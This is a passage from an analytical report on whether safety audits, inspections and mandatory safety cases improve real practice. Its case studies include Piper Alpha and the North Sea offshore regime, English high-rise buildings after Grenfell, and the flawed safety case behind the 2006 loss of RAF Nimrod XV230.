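Companies also audit themselves, or pay others to do it, far more often than a government inspector calls. An audit usually ends in a list of corrective actions that managers must take to address the problems it found. *Audit masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examined 327 corrective actions and found only a weak link to physical improvements in safety. It concludes that audits provide reassurance rather than fix serious safety problems. An audit at the depot, for example, might find a missing signature on a welding permit and lead to a reminder to all supervisors, while the storm drain stays open.

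A count of corrective actions does not show how many injuries an audit prevents. An instruction to rewrite a form may change the work if it makes a supervisor take a second vapour reading, while a new handrail can be a waste of money. An auditor who visits a well-equipped site may also find little to correct except paperwork. The study is still a useful check on the claim, common in company reports, that closing a high percentage of audit actions makes a site safer. Hutchinson, who works in safety, told the podcast The Safety of Work that he had become disillusioned with how much safety work he had to do, which "wasn't helping". He studied audits partly to understand why.

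One explanation is how regulators write their rules. In *How deregulation can become overregulation*, Størkersen and colleagues (2020) found that firms' own rules multiply when the state stops prescribing details and instead requires firms to achieve certain functions. If the law requires the depot to prevent a vapour fire, the company has to show an auditor how it does so, and a procedure with twelve boxes is easier to show than an experienced supervisor's judgement. If an auditor finds a weakness, the safest response is to add a thirteenth box, and a manager who later removed it would have to explain why if anything went wrong. The company ends up with more rules than the state would have written, although no outside body required them.

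This is awkward for goal-based regulation, including mandatory safety cases, because it faces the same pressure to add rules. The pressure comes more from how auditors check compliance than from the goals themselves. An auditor who asked the supervisor to walk round the site and explain where vapour might collect would give the company less reason to add tick-boxes.

People may not follow a reporting procedure even when its purpose is obvious. The international code for ship safety requires shipping companies to have a procedure for reporting accidents and hazardous situations, so that others can learn from them. In *Decoupled implementation?*, Xue, Tang and Walters found a gap between the formal reporting system and actual reporting on Chinese ships. An auditor who boards in port can see that the forms exist and that somebody has filled in a few, but she cannot see the incidents at sea that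 nobody wrote down. A sailor has little reason to record a mistake if he may lose his next contract for it.

A change in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. More reports could mean a more dangerous ship or a more honest crew, as with the American plants whose recorded injuries doubled after the fines. To find out which, somebody would have to compare the reports with a source the crew does not control, such as repair bills or medical records.

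### What the inspector examines

The table sets out who checked what in the main studies, what could happen to those who did badly, and what the researchers found.

| Study | Check | Possible consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Bree and Stoopendaal | State inspectors examine management systems | A critical report and a discussion | New risk scores, plans and committees; no data on harm to patients |
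| Levine and colleagues | State inspectors visit workplaces and enforce safety rules | Orders to fix violations, and fines | 9.4 per cent fewer injuries |
| Toffel and Short, in Government Executive | Plants look for their own violations | Penalties from the EPA remain possible | Fewer toxic releases, but only at plants with clean records |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Certification auditors examine management systems | No certificate | 20 per cent fewer injuries and illnesses |
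| Dyreborg and colleagues | Certification auditors examine management systems | No certificate | No further fall in severe accidents |
| Hutchinson and colleagues | Auditors produce corrective actions | Managers must complete the actions | Weak link to physical improvements |

It is probably partly true that inspectors change the work when they look at the workplace and change the documents when they look at management systems. A missing machine guard is hard to explain away and the obvious remedy is to fit one, whereas the obvious response to criticism of a risk analysis is to lengthen it.

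But the studies also measured different things. Levine and colleagues counted injuries but not paperwork, so the Californian firms may also have produced a great deal of new paperwork. De Bree and Stoopendaal looked at dashboards and talked to managers, so they would have missed a fall in patient injuries. The American certification study found fewer injuries after auditors had examined management systems, which does not fit the simple conclusion. No study here compared injuries at similar firms after inspectors with the same powers had examined the shop floor at some and the office at others.

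The importance of penalties is also unclear. Cal/OSHA's inspections worked and it can fine firms, but it inspected them whether they wanted it or not. The Dutch inspectors succeeded without penalties among organisations that had invited them in. Those organisations were the easiest to persuade, so a regulator that gave up fines because of this result would probably struggle with companies that refused to cooperate. The EPA programme suggests that regulators could offer cooperation to firms with good records and keep inspecting the rest.

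### From everyday injuries to major accidents

Many countries require companies with major hazards to audit their safety management. In *The Process Safety Audit*, a conference talk from the European Process Safety Centre, Allford (2014) described widespread doubt about these audits and asked in the subtitle whether they give a false sense of security. Le Coze and Dupré argue in *Is it time, in the process industry, to question the limits of audits?* that the usual methods of assessing safety do not reflect what researchers now know about how disasters happen. They use the Deepwater Horizon blowout to illustrate how many technical and organisational matters can be involved. Neither work measures whether audits prevent accidents, which would be very difficult because such events are so rare.

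The obvious alternative is to study accidents and ask what the earlier audits missed, as Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae did in a companion paper, *How audits fail according to accident investigations*. This can reveal recurring weaknesses, but it depends on the judgement of investigators who already know what failed. Le Coze and Dupré list this retrospective fallacy among the reasons experts still disagree about whether such disasters are avoidable. An audit that overlooked one corroded pipe among 3,000 looks careless after that pipe has burst, but the same audit may have found a dozen other faults that nobody will investigate because they never led to an accident.

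How far the Californian result applies to major accidents depends on why injuries fell. If inspections made managers more attentive to danger in general, an inspected chemical plant might also take better care of its shut-off valves and gas alarms. If the firms merely repaired the faults inspectors found, the benefit would be limited to the kinds of fault a visitor can see in a day. The firms in the study were also small, with an average of 34 employees and a single site. They had nothing like an oil platform's layers of technical protection, in which one valve may matter only if two other safeguards have failed.

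Suppose an inspector visits the depot for a day and finds a pump belt without a guard, a ladder with a missing rung and two men handling solvent without gloves. The company fixes all three problems within a month, and over the next few years perhaps one worker avoids losing a finger. This is real recoupling, since the rules about guards, ladders and gloves now govern the work, and it is worth the cost of the visit.

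She also watches the Monday test, in which the technician runs the pump for the full time and records the actual pressure. She has no reason to object unless she knows that the outlet valve should be open, and an expert on ladders could easily not know this. An inspector who specialised in fire protection would probably ask to see water at the farthest hydrant, but the regulator would have to employ such a person, give her the afternoon and let her discharge the water into the yard.

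## Did compulsory safety cases change practice offshore and in high-rise housing?

The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea had pumps that could start automatically in a fire and spray seawater over the plant. On the evening of 6 July 1988 the pumps were on manual, because the crew switched them over when divers were working so that the intakes would not suck a diver in. An explosion then cut the crew off from the controls, and nobody managed to start the pumps. The fire destroyed the platform, and 167 people died.

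Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, recommended safety cases, which have been compulsory for every offshore installation in British waters since the end of November 1995. Operators made real improvements to their installations while preparing the first safety cases. But a decade later, inspectors found the plant in poor condition on more than half the installations they visited.

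### What Cullen found on Piper Alpha

The Piper Alpha disaster began with unfinished maintenance. The day shift had removed a safety valve from one of two pumps that moved condensate, a flammable liquid that comes up with natural gas, and had closed the open pipe with a metal plate. Each shift was supposed to learn about such jobs through the platform's permit system, but the night shift did not learn that the valve was missing. When the other pump stopped, they started this one, and condensate leaked past the plate and exploded. The fire later burst the gas pipelines that linked the platform to others, and the escaping gas fed the fire. Many of the dead had gathered in the living quarters, which filled with smoke while they waited for a rescue that did not come.

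Cullen found that staff regularly departed from the written permit procedure. Managers assumed the system worked because nobody had told them otherwise, which is close to the logic of confidence that Meyer and Rowan described. Outside scrutiny had not helped, because a government inspector who visited the platform in June 1988 missed faults that were fairly easy to find. Cullen doubted that a regulator could learn much from this kind of inspection about how an operator managed safety.

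Cullen also found that the company had looked only superficially at what a major gas fire could do to the platform. A general rule could not have replaced a study of the platform itself, because installations differ in age, layout and pipeline connections. He therefore wanted each operator to study the major hazards of its own installation and set out how it controlled them, mainly to satisfy itself but also to convince the regulator. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, his report made 106 recommendations, 57 for HSE to carry out and 40 for the operators.

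### What an operator has to write and revise

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) sets out what the first regulations required. Each safety case had to show that the company's management system was adequate for meeting its legal duties, and that the company had reduced the risk to people from major accidents to the lowest level reasonably practicable, or would do so. A safety case could therefore rest partly on promises. Operators of existing installations had until 30 November 1993 to submit one and two more years to get it accepted. Operators also had to write safety cases for new designs, for dismantling a platform, and for joint operations.

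Later versions of the regulations added checks on whether the safety case stayed accurate. From 1996, an independent and competent person had to verify each installation's safety-critical elements, as HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* describes. These are the parts, such as gas detectors and shutdown valves, that exist to prevent or limit a major accident, or whose failure could contribute substantially to one. The next version, in force from 2006, required operators to thoroughly review the whole safety case every five years. The interval had previously been three years, according to Offshore magazine's *UK safety reviewed* (2005).

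The present regulations date from 2015 and implement a European directive that followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Under them, HSE's *Thorough Reviews* tells operators to consult the workers' safety representatives, look for improvements in the light of new knowledge, make any changes the review shows are necessary and send HSE a summary within 28 days. At the riverside depot, such a review would be a good opportunity to notice that the river was getting lower, but it would come too late for a valve that seized up in the second year.

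### What operators changed at first

Operators had already begun to alter their platforms before the regulations existed. Oil & Gas Journal reports that they installed another 57 systems to shut off pipelines on the seabed, at a cost of more than £250 million. These systems stop pipelines from feeding a fire on the platform, as pipelines had done on Piper Alpha. These early changes make it hard to isolate the effect of the safety cases, and some operators may have acted because they knew the regulations were coming.

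The best evidence on the next few years comes from HSE's evaluation, which draws on HSE records up to March 1995 and surveys by Aberdeen University researchers. When HSE's assessors had a concern about a safety case, they sent the company a formal note. By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes about problems that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept the case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance.

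Some safety cases led to visible changes. Owners of drilling rigs fitted new equipment for separating gas from drilling mud and agreed to add heat protection along the route to the lifeboats. The operator of a floating production platform replaced six mooring lines. HSE told one rig owner that it had neither shown its risks to be tolerable nor committed to upgrading, and the owner withdrew its case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. Such changes cost from about £10,000 to £8 million.

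But most notes had no such effect. In a small sample of safety cases, about 10 per cent of the notes led to engineering changes or significant changes in management. Another 45 per cent led the company to clarify its argument, and 45 per cent led it to send more information. So HSE's questions mainly improved the document. These figures may understate the effect of the regulations, though, because a company that expects a specialist to read its safety case has a reason to fix the obvious problems first. HSE thought this indirect effect might be at least as large as the direct one, but could not measure it.

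Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations by the deadline. The lack of refusals does not mean that approval was automatic, because HSE accepted many of these cases only after the operator had committed to a major programme of improvements. The withdrawal of one rig also suggests that at least one owner took the possibility of refusal seriously.

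HSE also estimated the fall in risk from thirteen safety cases that gave figures for the risk of death before and after the planned work. Together they implied four deaths a year before the work and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70 per cent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 per cent of the reduction.

These are predictions, based on calculations by the operators' own staff and contractors, and the operators had not yet finished the work. The starting figure also looks too high to apply widely. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so the same risk everywhere would have meant about 50 deaths a year, or another Piper Alpha roughly every three years. The industry's record was much better than that. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the calculations exaggerated both the danger and the number of deaths the work would prevent. HSE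 also cautioned that other legislation and commercial plans had probably contributed to the reduction.

The Aberdeen researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, and most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. Most managers thought the important changes were in attitudes, procedures and management rather than equipment. Some complained of bureaucracy, and one drilling company objected to writing separate safety cases for rigs of identical design. Many companies had hired outside contractors to calculate the risks. Using outsiders was a missed opportunity, judging by the budget agency that Tilcsik studied, where experts changed practice because they worked inside the organisation.

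The researchers also collected questionnaires from 1,102 workers who were flying out to installations. The need for an accepted safety case made 72 per cent of them more confident, they said, that somebody was managing or reducing the risks, but they could have felt this way whether or not the platforms were safer. Nearly a quarter thought that a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, and more than a fifth thought that HSE wrote it.

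The new mooring lines and the withdrawn rig are better evidence, because HSE could connect them to particular objections. They show that some of the first safety cases made installations safer. The next question is whether operators kept their equipment in the state the cases described.

### Ten years later

Oil prices were low in the 1990s, and companies cut their offshore staff and did less maintenance. In 2002, two people died as a direct result of equipment or structures being in poor condition. In 2004, HSE began Key Programme 3 (KP3), a three-year series of inspections of how companies maintained their safety-critical elements.

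Powell (2008), then head of HSE's Offshore Division, reports in *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity* that the inspectors visited nearly 100 installations belonging to 33 companies. Offshore Technology puts the sample at 40 per cent of the 250 platforms in British waters, which makes it much better evidence than a handful of case studies. The visits were also thorough. According to HSE's *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*, each team had two specialists and a general inspector. They asked the company standard questions and recorded the state of the plant and the results of tests on individual items, such as shutdown valves. They marked each topic green, amber or red, and a central committee later reviewed the marks.

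The plant was in poor physical condition at more than half of the sites, and inspectors found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance, according to SHP's *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry* (2009). That is about 14 years of work for one person. Oil & Gas Journal's *UK's HSE criticizes North Sea energy structure* reported in November 2007 that HSE had threatened companies with closure or prosecution if they did not improve.

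Powell reports that companies had reasonable control over the main structures and the main pipes and vessels that contained oil and gas, but that valves and other secondary equipment were getting worse. Performance also varied widely between installations of the same company, and Powell found the same variation in aspects of management that do not depend on age. This suggests that the age of the North Sea's platforms was not the whole explanation.

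The ten mobile drilling rigs in the sample did better than the platforms on most topics, but not on the maintenance of safety-critical elements. The inspectors were especially worried about two safeguards that had been central issues after Piper Alpha: the temporary refuge, where people shelter from smoke and fire until they can leave, and the deluge system, which sprays water on a fire.

### Which links had failed?

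A safety case is supposed to govern a technician's work through a series of documents. The operator identifies a possible major accident and the equipment that protects against it, then writes a performance standard stating what the equipment must be able to do. The maintenance department turns this standard into work orders, which the technician follows when testing or repairing the equipment.

A platform's safety case might assume that a valve will shut off the gas within 20 seconds of an alarm. KP3 found problems at every step needed for that assumption to hold in a real leak.

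| Link | What the inspectors found | What could happen to the valve | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| From goal to management system | Performance standards that nobody could measure, or that took no account of differences between installations | The standard says only that it must "close reliably", so a valve that takes 90 seconds passes | Means-ends decoupling |
| From management system to practice | Large maintenance backlogs and a low priority for repairs | The technician reports that it sticks, but nobody repairs it for months | Policy-practice decoupling |
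| From practice to outcome | Too few tests of complete safety systems | Technicians test the detector and the valve separately, and miss a broken cable between them | Means-ends decoupling |

The backlogs are the clearest evidence, and they point to policy-practice decoupling. Companies had written down what maintenance their equipment needed and then did not do enough of it. They could usually do this openly, because a manager could assess the risk of running with a faulty part and formally postpone the repair. This still looks like decoupling, even though staff followed the company's postponement procedure, because the maintenance schedule was based on the hazards, while repairs were often postponed for lack of people or money. Allowing repeated delays without new evidence that the equipment can wait is much like shortening the depot's pump test because the technician never has time to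 finish it.

The poor performance standards made the backlogs harder to notice. Powell says that managers onshore could not monitor whether their safety-critical elements met the standards, because the documents often gave no pass/fail test. Senior managers saw figures on everyday injuries, which could look good even while a deluge system was rusting. Many companies' internal audits checked only whether people had followed procedures. So the means-ends gap in the written standards probably prolonged the policy-practice gap in maintenance.

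Offshore workers often did not understand how their equipment related to the safety case. This matters when a technician does not have time for every job, because a door that does not close properly looks like a minor nuisance to somebody who does not know that it keeps smoke out of the refuge.

Some of this should not have surprised HSE. In its 1995 evaluation, it had listed what inspectors should check after it accepted a safety case, including the company's own audits, the testing of emergency arrangements and progress with promised improvements. Companies also claimed in their safety cases that they performed better than average because they were continuously improving, but Powell says few had a formal structure for doing so. An assessor could have asked for evidence of continuous improvement before accepting the case.

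KP3 is a limited test of safety cases. HSE had no similar group of installations without safety cases, so the plant might have been in worse condition under the old rules. The programme also concentrated on maintenance, so it cannot show how many safety cases had missed a hazard altogether. It does show that an accepted safety case was weak protection against a decade of cost-cutting unless someone went offshore to inspect the plant.

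### What happened after the inspections

Companies responded to KP3 with repairs as well as paperwork. On the twentieth anniversary of Piper Alpha, the responsible minister asked HSE to review the industry's progress, according to HSE's *Key programme final reports*. Energy Voice, which covers the industry, quotes the 2009 review's finding of "considerable evidence" that companies were replacing old plant and repairing structures, though much of the work was unfinished. Companies had also dealt with serious problems in fire doors and deluge systems. Several had given their senior engineers more authority, and offshore staff told HSE that this helped them.

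However, some performance standards still could not be measured, and HSE thought managers too often postponed repairs they should have made. Companies found it easier to replace a corroded pipe than to rewrite the standards that should have helped them detect the corrosion. Energy Voice also found it worrying that operators had acted only under pressure from the regulator.

The improvement in maintenance may not have lasted. Offshore Engineer (2016) reports that the maintenance backlog had been rising since 2009. In November 2014 HSE served a notice on BP because the company had not considered how a huge backlog on its Bruce platform affected the installation's overall safety. Some people in the industry attributed the rise to KP3, since companies that inspect their equipment more closely will find more to repair. Even if they are right, the faults still needed repair, and the notice to BP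 suggests that operators could again let backlogs grow without assessing their combined effect on safety.

### What leaks can show

Major accidents are too rare to show whether the regulations work, as the earlier calculation for 200 installations illustrated. Oil and gas leaks are much more frequent, and Piper Alpha began with one. HSE classes the more serious leaks as major or significant releases. Its 2009 review analysed the releases from 1996 to 2009. According to Energy Voice, the number of major and significant releases fell steadily until 2005–06, did not improve between 2006 and 2008, and then began to fall again. There were still about 60 significant releases a year.

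A yearly count of 60 is large enough to reveal a large change. On the same assumptions as that calculation, chance alone would usually keep the count between about 45 and 75. A fall to 30 would therefore be hard to attribute to chance, while a fall to 55 would be little evidence of a real change.

The figures are encouraging, but they cannot show that safety cases caused the improvement. They begin in 1996, after HSE had accepted a safety case for every existing installation, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. A separate HSE campaign in 2000 and 2001, which investigated every reported release, may also have contributed. Production varies from year to year, which changes how much oil and gas there is to leak. The figures also depend on operators reporting their own leaks, although a large release is hard to hide on a crowded platform.

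Leaks are also only one possible cause of disaster. A platform can collapse in a storm or a ship can hit it, and fewer leaking valves would not prevent either. The figures end in 2009, so they cannot show whether the rising backlog of the following years led to more leaks, or whether the 2015 regulations made any difference.

### Leveson, Steinzor and the replies

After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the United States considered adopting safety cases. Hopkins notes in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that the presidential commission on the blowout recommended an approach similar to the North Sea's. Two American academics argued against it in 2011, and both thought its supporters had little proof of success.

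Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies system accidents and had advised the commission, wrote that industries with safety cases and goal-based rules, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, who reviewed her paper, replied that she had not substantiated this and that published data from the North Sea did not support it. His objection seems right on the evidence here, since serious leaks became less frequent for most of the period after 1996. But the lack of evidence that safety cases do harm does not show that they prevent accidents.

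Leveson's argument about confirmation bias is stronger. In a 2014 mailing-list post, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she argued that people who set out to support a conclusion tend to look for evidence in its favour and overlook the rest. An engineer whose task is to show that a platform is safe may therefore never ask how it could explode. She held that most of the published safety cases she had seen were incorrect for this reason. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, British safety-case researchers, argue that some criticisms of safety cases rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write them only at the end of a project, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk.

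The offshore regime has a partial safeguard, because HSE's assessors read each case for weaknesses. In the 1995 sample, about 40 per cent of their notes concerned the analysis of hazards and risks. But assessors can work only with what they know about the installation, so in a desk review they will not easily find a hazard that the operator has left out.

Rena Steinzor, a law professor, used the neglected plant in the North Sea as evidence against the regime. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), she added that the United States had only 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, far too few to judge a separate safety case for each. She also objected that British safety cases are confidential. Only the company, the regulator and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives can see a whole one, so outsiders cannot check whether it is any good.

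She also warned, according to the trade union magazine Hazards, that companies copy generic text from one safety document to another. Her example was BP's plan for an oil spill in the Gulf, which listed walruses among the local wildlife. This was an American spill plan, not a British safety case, so it is weak evidence about the North Sea. But the risk exists wherever one company writes many similar documents, and KP3's generic performance standards are a milder version of the same fault.

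Supporters can read KP3 the opposite way, as evidence that the regime worked, if slowly, because the regulator discovered the neglect, threatened to close installations and got many of them repaired. Both readings are partly right, since the inspections led to repairs that the accepted documents had not. Steinzor's point about the number of inspectors is therefore her most important, because a country that copied the documents without the inspectors would get the part of the British system that KP3 showed to be weak.

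The complaint that the evidence is thin is also fair. By the end of 1995 the industry had spent an estimated £1.2 to £1.4 billion on complying with the safety case regulations alone. Because the regulations applied to every installation, nobody can compare similar British platforms with and without a safety case. HSE's *Post Implementation Review* (2020) recommended keeping the 2005 regulations where they still applied, but HSE was reviewing a system it runs itself.

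### High-rise housing in England

England introduced safety case reports for tall residential buildings after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, in which 72 people died. Under the Building Safety Act 2022, the person or company responsible for an occupied building at least 18 metres or seven storeys high must assess the risks of fire spreading and of the structure failing, take reasonable steps to control them, and explain those steps in the report.

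The Building Safety Regulator calls in buildings for review in stages, starting with those it considers riskier. According to Chambers' *A year of transition for the Building Safety Regulator*, the present groups include buildings over 30 metres tall with at least 11 homes, buildings with a type of combustible cladding, and blocks built from large concrete panels between 1957 and 1973. When the regulator calls in a building, the responsible person must apply for a certificate and submit the safety case report.

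There is little public evidence so far on how many reports the regulator has accepted or refused, which faults it finds most often, or how many buildings owners have altered as a result. It is too early to say whether the reports have changed practice.

The high-rise regime differs from the offshore one in ways that could matter. HSE can stop a platform from operating by refusing its safety case, but refusing a certificate does not by itself empty a block of flats, and residents may have nowhere else to go. A landlord also often knows less about its building than an oil company knows about its platform. The owner of a concrete-panel block, for example, may not know whether the joints were ever strengthened. It could write a tidy report from the original drawings or open up some walls to check. If the regulator insists on opening up the walls, the report may lead to repairs that nobody knew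 the building needed.

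## What went wrong with the Nimrod safety case, and did the reforms work?

The engineers who wrote the safety case for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), listed the hazard that later destroyed one of the aircraft. They numbered it H73 but never finished assessing it. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

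The defence secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident. Its executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, calls the work "a lamentable job from start to finish". Much of what Haddon-Cave criticised was work that people were supposed to do and didn't. That failure needs a different remedy from a safety case that has become a ritual, though people often cite the Nimrod as an example of ritual.

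### A hot pipe beside the fuel

The Nimrod's crew could shut down an engine in flight to save fuel and later restart it with hot air piped from another engine through the cross-feed duct. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) explains in a summary of the case that the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay where leaking fuel could collect. In his speech *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave put the temperature of the hot pipes at 400 degrees.

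The danger built up in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. Its successor, British Aerospace, extended the hot pipework when it added a cooling system in about 1979, then installed permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, reached the bay and ignited on the hot duct. A leaking fuel coupling was the second most likely source.

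He was certain about the duct but less so about the fuel. Enemy forces near the crash site had cut short the examination, and most of the wreckage later disappeared, so the RAF's board of inquiry had to rely on photographs and recording equipment. British and American air accident specialists confirmed the board's main conclusions, and Haddon-Cave accepted them as a sound basis for his own work.

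### Four years of assessment

Work on the safety case lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to figures from the review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. Safety cases became compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, when this one was already under way. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

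BAE Systems had to identify and assess each of the aircraft's hazards. When it handed over its reports in 2004, 40 per cent of the hazards were still "Open" and 30 per cent were "Unclassified". The two figures overlap because some hazards were both, including H73, which concerned the hot duct. The reports gave only a vague recommendation for further work on many of the open hazards.

Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much work it had left unfinished. At the handover meetings, it gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had completed the task properly. Both could have found the gaps by reading the reports, but the project team did not read them carefully, and QinetiQ approved the work without reading any. QinetiQ's representative at the critical meeting had also not been adequately briefed.

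The project team then had to decide what to do about the outstanding risks. Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by combining the severity of the outcome with its probability, so a fire that would destroy the aircraft can count as acceptable if the assessors think it improbable enough. The team rated H73 "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. The team had left a relatively junior person to manage the project without adequate supervision.

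In November 2004, about four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The team still had time to look at H73 again.

The Nimrod case resembles that of the Boeing 787 battery, where each organisation relied on the previous one's analysis. BAE Systems could point to a customer who had accepted its work, and the project team could point to an independent adviser. This is the logic of confidence that Meyer and Rowan described, but they did not think it required deception. With the Nimrod, one party knew the others' confidence was misplaced and chose not to correct it.

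### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave also described a general malaise in which the people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They saw the safety case as paperwork that would confirm what they already knew. This is an extreme form of the confirmation bias that Leveson warned about, since the assessors had reached their conclusion before they began.

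The assumption was not stupid, since an aircraft with a serious and frequent fault would probably have revealed it in 30 years. But such a record can also be luck. Consider a fleet that loses an aircraft to fire once every 20 years on average. On the same assumptions as the earlier calculation for 200 installations, the probability of no such fire in 30 years is

$$e^{-30/20} \approx 0.22$$

So a fleet with that much danger has better than a one in five chance of a perfect record over the period.

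The Nimrod's record was also shorter than it looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about 12 years when BAE Systems began its work. At the same rate of fires, the chance of no fires in 12 years is about 55 per cent. The RAF had also begun to use the aircraft more heavily, over Kosovo and later Afghanistan and Iraq, so the early years of maritime patrols were a poor guide to the risk in 2005.

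Haddon-Cave noted in his 2017 speech that the fleet had fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, and that these had not alarmed anyone. He called this the normalisation of deviance, the term Vaughan used for the shuttle's damaged seals. Each leak that did not start a fire made the next one look less serious, although any leak could start a fire if it reached a hot surface.

### Was it a ritual or unfinished work?

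One way to test whether the Nimrod safety case was an example of means-ends decoupling is to ask which faults would have remained if everyone had followed the rules and plans.

| Fault | What somebody should have done | Would doing it have removed the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems left hazards open and unclassified | Assess every hazard | Yes |
| QinetiQ approved reports it had not read | Read them, as the relevant standards required | Probably, because a reader would have noticed the open hazards |
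| The project team did not follow its own safety management plan or properly appoint an independent safety adviser | Do both | Probably |
| The project team rated H73 "Tolerable" | Rate the hazard | Not by itself, because the team did give it a rating |
| People assumed that the Nimrod was safe | No particular step | No |

The first three faults are examples of policy-practice decoupling. BAE Systems did not do the analysis it had agreed to do, and the other two organisations did not do the checks that would have exposed this. An inspector who knew almost nothing about aircraft could have found the problem by counting the hazards marked "Open" in the reports.

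The rating of H73 is harder to classify. The team performed the step but got it badly wrong. Had they followed every procedure but still believed the aircraft was safe, they might have given H73 the same rating. But a competent assessment would have required them to find out how hot the duct became and whether fuel could reach it. They would then have had to explain why a pipe hot enough to ignite fuel was acceptable where fuel could collect, which would have been difficult however much they trusted the aircraft.

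Haddon-Cave was confident that proper work would have prevented the accident. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) cites his finding to support the view that safety cases are crucial, provided that people use them effectively. His conclusion seems right, although nobody can be certain about an assessment that never took place. Engineers working in 2003 might well have missed the most probable source of the fuel, an overflow during refuelling, because it became clear only from evidence that emerged after the board of inquiry. But they did not need to identify every source. If they had recognised that any leak could reach the hot duct, and had insulated the duct or stopped using it, they would have protected the aircraft wherever the fuel came from.

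The regulations required a safety case in order to identify, assess and reduce dangers that could destroy an aircraft, and by that standard the work was incomplete. The case looks more like a ritual if the rule is taken to be only "every aircraft must have a safety case". On that reading, the ministry obeyed the rule without making XV230 safer, which would be means-ends decoupling. But that reading makes the three organisations look more obedient than they were.

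Some of Haddon-Cave's wider criticisms do concern means and ends. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* lists general shortcomings he found in safety cases: companies wrote them only to comply with a requirement, auditors checked the process instead of the product, and the people who operated the equipment had little part in them. A team could carry out such a process perfectly and learn very little about its aircraft. So the Nimrod safety case had both kinds of gap, but the unfinished work explains H73 more directly.

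Stricter enforcement might therefore have been enough. Requiring BAE Systems to close every hazard with evidence would probably have drawn attention to the duct.

### Cuts and reorganisation

Haddon-Cave thought the three organisations explained only part of the failure. According to a chapter of *The Nimrod Review*, a team that reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness in 1998 reported low staffing, declining experience and "perceived overstretch generally", and asked managers to be especially attentive to threats to safety. But a defence review that year began a long series of cuts and reorganisations. The organisation responsible for supporting aircraft had to reduce its costs by 20 per cent within five years, and managers concentrated on that target instead.

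This helps to explain why a junior person ended up running the project, but it explains BAE Systems' conduct less convincingly. Cuts at the ministry may have made officials less likely to ask questions, but they did not oblige BAE Systems to conceal information from them.

The website *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, by a critic of the review, disputes that the failures began in 1998. The date matters because undoing the reorganisations of that period would not have been enough if the ministry had already been neglecting airworthiness before then. The site also partly defends the head of the project team.

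### What those criticised said

Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: five from the ministry, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* sets out his criticism of each. Bob Ainsworth, then defence secretary, told Parliament that the officers concerned had moved to posts with no responsibility for safety, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer.

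The same report quotes Haddon-Cave's view that BAE Systems had been "in denial" throughout his review. But after he published it, the company acknowledged failings in how it had applied its internal processes and procedures, accepted full responsibility for them and apologised unreservedly, in a statement reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*. This amounts to an admission of policy-practice decoupling, since the company had procedures and did not follow them. The admission is narrower than Haddon-Cave's finding that the company had deliberately withheld information.

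In the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009), Ainsworth apologised on behalf of the ministry and the RAF. The head of the project team, Air Commodore George Baber, had already given evidence to the coroner's inquest. According to a news report copied to the aviation forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, he said that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable". He admitted that the meeting should have graded it higher and that this should have led to further action, and said that nobody would have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if they had known then what they knew by the inquest. That is probably true, but the people at the meeting could have known more if they had read the reports.

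The coroner recommended grounding the fleet until the RAF had completed certain repairs, and accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave disagreed with this remedy and thought the coroner had misunderstood the legal standard of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. He attributed the ministry's faults to structure, culture and procedure, not indifference. This judgement might look lenient, since the ministry had provided offices and some staff for his review. Pennington mentions these arrangements but thought the review's conclusions and its naming of individuals left no doubt about its independence.

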